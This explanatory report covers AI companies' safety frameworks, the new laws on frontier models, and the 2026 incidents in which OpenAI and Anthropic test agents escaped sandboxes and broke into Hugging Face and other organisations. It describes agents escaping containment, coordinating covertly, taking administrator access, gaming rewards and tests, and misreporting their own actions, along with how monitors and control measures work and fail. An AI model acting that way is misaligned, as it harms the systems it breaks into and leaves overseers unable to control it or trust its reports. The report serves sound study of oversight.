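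### The policy that dropped its pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February it published a complete rewrite, version 3.0, that omitted this commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, had judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic added that governments had become more interested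 in competition than in safety. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company will grade itself on but does not have to meet. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company is going ahead.

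Part of the old pledge remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay a model if it has clear evidence of a large lead over its competitors but cannot yet show that the risk is contained. It will also delay a model if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. The first ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it would rarely apply in a close race.

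Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the conditions already attached to the old pledge. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this to cover any rival that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

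Williams and Freund were negative about the rewrite at first but later favoured it on balance. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and using the footnote, because keeping it would have given staff a reason to play down the danger from each new model. But they pointed out that a pause would have warned the public in a way that a report could not, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out.

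The honesty argument is convincing for the pledge, but it does less to explain a change in the thresholds for automated research. The old policy had two, and the lower one covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the lower threshold and kept a version of the higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the new Risk Reports may cover much of the same ground, but the company still dropped the threshold when it was becoming harder to show that its models were below it.

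The rewrite also removed the policy's references to cyberattacks, a risk Anthropic had been assessing but for which it had never set a formal threshold. Less than two months later, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's most important release decision that spring therefore concerned a danger its framework had no threshold for, and the July version still doesn't include one.

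### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cyberattacks and has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

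In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks under its safety framework. By August it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, making Astra the first model to reach that level.

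OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results cover fewer targets than the word "many" suggests, so OpenAI seems to have applied its threshold cautiously.

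The same announcement contained the decision to release Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI believed that its safeguards were now sufficient. One of its figures was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but persistence could still defeat it. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

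1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and account monitoring. The calculation does show why the company needed those other defences.

OpenAI's staff followed the framework, even delaying parts of Astra's development while they strengthened its safeguards. But the rule for Critical models has the same weakness as the borrowed safety levels. The company has to protect a Critical model during development, but it learns that the model is Critical only when much of that work is over. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests that led to the designation and approved the safeguards. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

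### Grading the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared all twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, divided into four groups. One researcher scored the governance group and another scored the other three, and two more checked all 780 scores. A company got 0 per cent for a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent for one it fulfilled to the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

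The four groups carry equal weight. Anthropic's overall score, for example, is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34 per cent.

Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
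| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The last row shows an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score three times the median. The gap between its score and the median is widest for governance, where companies could copy arrangements such as internal audit from other industries but mostly have not. The imaginary company scores lowest on analysing risks, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Every real company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and hardly any committed to looking for unidentified kinds of danger.

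These scores measure what the companies wrote down. A company with good safeguards but a thin document would score badly, and one that set a threshold far too high could still get credit for having it. AI Lab Watch, which also grades AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, partly because it looked at more than the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study scored Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite.

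### Are the frameworks fantasy documents?

The frameworks could be called fantasy documents, Lee Clarke's term for plans written mainly to reassure outsiders. They borrow their vocabulary from industries with long experience, and companies point to them when governments ask about safety. If that description is right, staff will ignore the frameworks when they start to matter.

xAI fits this prediction best. It released its Grok 4 model without the usual public report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. A draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded them. The final version, published the month after the model came out, no longer contained those thresholds.

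Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern less well. Anthropic built its filters largely to meet its own ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product after it came close to a threshold. Staff at both companies used their frameworks in making decisions that cost money. Stelling and colleagues similarly consider the frameworks in general more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

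The charge is fairer for the more distant promises. Anthropic published safety levels above ASL-3 with hardly any content, and implied that it would pause under conditions it later judged unworkable. Those parts reassured people, and the company withdrew them before they could bind it. The withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

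### How the promises became law

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a product-safety law. Like the rules for machinery and toys, it regulated a product according to its intended purpose, so software for sorting job applications faced stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT appeared late in 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so lawmakers added separate rules for such models. The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

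A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just below the limit. With 120 billion parameters it would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above.

Computing power has a great advantage as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In that respect, it is more like a germ's hazard class than a test of ability is. But it measures the effort put into a model, and a later model may do more with less. Bengio and colleagues found that progress increasingly came from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power while they answer. The Act counts the computing used for refinement but not the computing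 used to answer. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, and a developer can argue that one above it is not.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Under the Code, developers write a framework with tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

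California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier models. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take, and then they must follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements. Zhang and colleagues list the deadlines for reporting incidents, the shortest of which are in the table:

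| Law | Shortest reporting deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
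| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, for safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. It counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a developer breaking its own framework.

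SB 53 also gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, because it holds each company to what it has written, and the most precise commitments carry the greatest legal risk. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, which lets it revise the policy freely. As a result, the law may not enforce the document the public knows best.

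Lawmakers adopted the frameworks before the companies had finished fixing them. The EU's Code called for tiers based on measurable capabilities in July 2025. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that its own preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. The laws could still do some good, because companies that had ignored their promises must publish something regulators can question them about. But the laws rely heavily on disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works when the overseer can understand the system and works less well when a model changes its behaviour under test. Rost's comparison of six arrangements relies on one person's ratings and cannot separate the effect of models changing their behaviour from that of the voluntary schemes' weak design.

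Each company still sets most of its own thresholds. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common ones, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this.

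OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. If a model gave the correct next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric average would be 1/4 and its perplexity 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Like computing power, perplexity is a single number that is easy to write into a rule. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

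## How OpenAI and Anthropic reorganised after their agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic reported that its own models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. The companies' safety frameworks were little help because they mostly covered models being prepared for release to customers. Over the next four months, both companies stopped tests, paused training and expanded their monitoring, and OpenAI also cancelled a release. When OpenAI stopped work, it had not finished writing the standards for restarting it.

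### The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. The agents worked in isolated computing environments (sandboxes), and OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet on 8 July through a shared service that supplied them with software. They found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and used them between 11 and 13 July to get into Hugging Face's working systems and copy four private collections of code. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, did the rest.

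Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach, who cites the company's timeline. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI's staff to the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

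Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. In all three breaches, an outside company's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Representative Greg Casar's office. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package on the real internet. Its recorded reasoning included the correct statement that this would be an attack if the environment were real, followed by the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. The trouble that the UK AI Security Institute reported with the same model on 4 August was separate from these three breaches.

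### What the rules had assumed

Both companies assumed that a test would stay inside its sandbox. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models only had to use a connection someone had left open. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An imperfect sandbox had been good enough for models that did not test its limits. In a post about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

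The rules were also written on the assumption that danger begins at release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, only a model rated Critical needed safeguards during development. OpenAI's newer compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk process to released models and only sometimes to models used internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, so it fell largely outside these rules. It also lacked the protections that OpenAI includes in its public products. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI's models became more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with those products' instructions and software. Anthropic's models also did their damage before normal release or apart from it, with safeguards deliberately reduced.

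A third assumption, that agents act one at a time, failed only at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. A test of one agent's ability would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

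Faulty test questions made all of this more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training behaved much better. Simulations are weaker evidence than a real incident, but the two findings point the same way.

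OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes a search for answers to the test. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a right answer reached in the wrong way. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

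### Two weeks of alerts

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw one using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared software service to communicate and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.

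On 4 July the agents overloaded the service, and it failed. Investigators found that the agents had given themselves administrator access. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

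OpenAI followed ordinary computer security practice. Its staff quickly repaired the flaw, informed the manufacturer and restored the service. This works when the intruder is an outsider whom the repair locks out, but these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company started more of them the next day. The research model had also been in training while the message board existed, so it may already have learned to look for such a board.

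OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. After the attack, it added a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and promised to specify who may pause or end the work involved. In June, that decision had depended on the advice of whoever was on call.

### The emergency measures of July and August

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by the next day OpenAI had blocked the test. Teams across the company worked on the response and reported to its executives. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down work with the whole family of research models, except for one version that staff found and stopped on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model behind the attack. Executives did this under their ordinary power to run the company. The Preparedness Framework did not require it, because OpenAI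 had not classified the model as Critical.

The next pause affected models that OpenAI did plan to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest such models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff did smaller ones to look for evidence that the model behaved as intended. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a shift of resources towards safety.

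By then OpenAI had firmer authority under its own rules, because on 7 August it had decided that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, which triggered the requirement for safeguards during development. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which is a fair admission that its rules had not covered what happened in July.

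Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. It restarted the outside tests by the end of August, after asking every organisation that ran them to follow new rules. Testers should now use a sealed sandbox with no internet by default, let the model try to escape from it under supervision before the real test, and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description of its surroundings ("You do not have internet access"). In the July cases, Claude had received the description, which was false and may have encouraged it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

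Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. It had restarted most of them by 31 August. The rest still needed either human review or a better version of the monitor.

### Watching sequences, and moving people

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the coding agents its staff used and on its most important training runs. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the full sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually may add up to a break-in.

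OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the people who receive a serious alert cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so a response could take an hour. On 11 July the agents had posted Hugging Face credentials for each other within 26 minutes of first getting internal data from its machines. The monitor would therefore have to catch them earlier, and OpenAI calculates that it would have done so more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it, so the rule that staff must pause when in doubt may matter more than the detectors.

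OpenAI estimated that monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers, although the figure varies a lot.

Anthropic's largest transfer of staff to security began in early April, months before the company discovered the break-ins. The security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because Anthropic had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers and that its own use of agents was growing too fast for its existing controls. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left their usual training work. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could go back, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later admitted that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The work had prepared for attacks on Anthropic and escapes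 from its own systems, but its models were getting into outside systems from systems run by other companies.

### The September pause and the cancelled model

In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. The Associated Press (AP) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The AP reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The condition is vague, and OpenAI would decide when it had met it.

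At the end of the month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It also sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

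OpenAI's published thresholds do not seem to have required this decision, because they measure what a model can do and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers would avoid an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the model. The decision is therefore limited evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

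### A safety case for a model still in training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The idea predated the emergency, as Cohen and colleagues' garbage can model would predict. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development.

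The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them. A developer who followed them would have to argue roughly four things:

1. **The training does not reward cheating.** Staff and agents check the tasks for faults, and the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the test.
2. **The model cannot get out.** Developers use versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach.
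3. **Someone will notice and stop it.** A live monitor can pause the run automatically, and the agents cannot alter the record of what they did.
4. **The evidence can be trusted.** Developers track whether the model recognises tests. They also keep its step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automatic graders, because a grader that punished suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans and act on them anyway.

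Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases have traditionally supported a decision to deploy a system. An oil platform stays recognisably the same between inspections, despite wear and modifications, whereas a training run is meant to change the model. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs behind the Hugging Face model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind had risen sharply as training continued. A safety case that was sound at the start of that run could have been wrong by the end. OpenAI's phrase "before continuing" is therefore sensible, because a single approval at the start would not be enough.

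Layers of protection are also harder to count. Suppose that a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that an agent able to defeat the first barrier has an even chance against each of the others. The figure becomes

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

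or one in 400. Industrial barriers can share a weakness too, but a leaking pipe does not search for it. In July, OpenAI's shared software service gave the agents both a way to the internet and a way to communicate, so two barriers depended on the same part.

The second claim on the list creates a practical difficulty. The best way to find out whether a sandbox will contain a new model is to have the model attack it, which means running the model before anyone knows whether it can escape. OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety analysis first. Anthropic asks testers to run the attack without internet access, and preferably inside a second sandbox. Both precautions reduce the risk, but testers still have to use the hazard itself to measure the danger, which plant inspectors seldom have to do.

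OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and not what happens when staff or customers start using the model.

### What replaced the pauses

Most of the pauses had ended by late autumn. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September account of that model, dates the restart of its largest run to 28 August. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, discusses resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

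| Measure | What was to end it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Evidence from smaller runs | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests | New rules for testers | Restarted by 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | A new monitor, and in some cases a review by a person | Mostly restarted by 31 August |
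| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Training resuming by 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date, since OpenAI cancelled the release | Still unreleased on 18 November |

Permanent rules replaced the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Frontier models are now trained without live internet access. OpenAI monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, and it reports having introduced safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, under the oversight of the board committee. The new rules cover the period before release, which the old ones mostly left out, but OpenAI still writes them and decides whether it has met them.

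OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models continuously attack the new training environment. According to its October post, their findings include escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI finding such weaknesses itself is much better than Hugging Face finding them, but three months into the repairs, these are the same kinds of failure as in July.

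### Quick learners or late ones?

The companies can reasonably argue that they learned quickly. OpenAI went public within a day of linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and five weeks later it published a detailed report that included warnings it had missed. It let outside researchers examine more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning and actions. In June it had kept a test running after agents were caught reaching other systems, but in September it stopped training on its best models over questions to a public chatbot. Anthropic looked for failures of its own as soon as it heard about OpenAI's, and published what it found within a week.

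The order of events before 20 July supports the less flattering view. Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a failure, and Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test with a deliberately faulty task that has no permitted solution.

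Anthropic had known about the underlying problem for months. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. It suspects this work prevented worse incidents, but that is hard to check.

Posen's theory that organisations change after an outside shock fits these events better than the idea that the companies learned from their own warnings. Both had useful information before anyone outside was hurt, and both made repairs in response, with Anthropic undertaking a large programme of them. But neither stopped its cyber tests for long until another company had suffered a break-in. At OpenAI, the people who saw the agents misbehave had no reliable way to tell those who could act on it, a problem Holley would have recognised.

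It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well OpenAI has repaired this. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on its premises. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. It could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators stated that the report disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. One of them, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

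METR has since asked for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that these would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's remedies address that cause. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has given its own answers on both the cause and the remedies. When it published its report, OpenAI had not yet explained why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and it said the review of its own procedures was unfinished.

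## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In an early example, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to longer arrangements with several research organisations. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and no law required them to let anyone in. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where government examiners work on the premises.

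### Testing a nearly finished model

Until then, outside testing usually meant that a company gave evaluators brief access to a model before its release. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how outside organisations ran their own tests, reviewed OpenAI's methods, or supplied specialists who tried the model on tasks from their fields. For some tests, OpenAI provided a version with fewer safeguards or let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final release candidates.

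Evaluators often had to hurry. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR thought it could have got better performance out of o3 and a related model, o4-mini, with more effort.

The contracts also gave OpenAI control over what evaluators could publish. In the excerpts OpenAI released, anything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needed written approval before publishing. The terms of the contract were confidential too. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and that payment never depended on the results, but readers had no reliable way to tell what an evaluator had left out.

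METR did not claim to be auditing anyone. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that it had piloted some informal procedures with companies and did not yet have formal arrangements for access. In May 2026, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for more access and editorial independence than evaluators had previously had. That month, before companies had placed outside evaluators on site, METR (2026) also published a review concluding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its case that the risk from automated AI research was low.

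### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model and let METR read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR sets a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then works out the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A simple curve of the kind METR fits to its results gives the chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours as

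p = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h),

where *h* is the horizon. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The measured horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
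| Leave it out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

None of these methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving them out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. The top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

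On the simple curve, a horizon of 11.3 hours would give the model a 41 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task, while a horizon of 270 hours would give it a 94 per cent chance. The longer horizon is about 24 times the shorter one, or roughly four and a half doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, the rate British ministers had cited for cyber skills, the gap would equal a year and a half of progress. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

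More time with the finished model might not have solved this. METR could see that the model cheated, but it would have needed the training records to find out which tasks had rewarded cheating. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted deeper access for another reason. In May, it argued that tests are weaker evidence once models can recognise them, so evaluators need to examine the models' internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026).

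Apollo Research has also proposed that outsiders assess training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. But an outsider could read sensitive records and report only the conclusion, and specialists in AI deception could work across several companies if such assessments became normal. The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for assessing training runs, because a pre-release test would not have covered the research prototype responsible for most of the attack.

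### From an essay to two agreements

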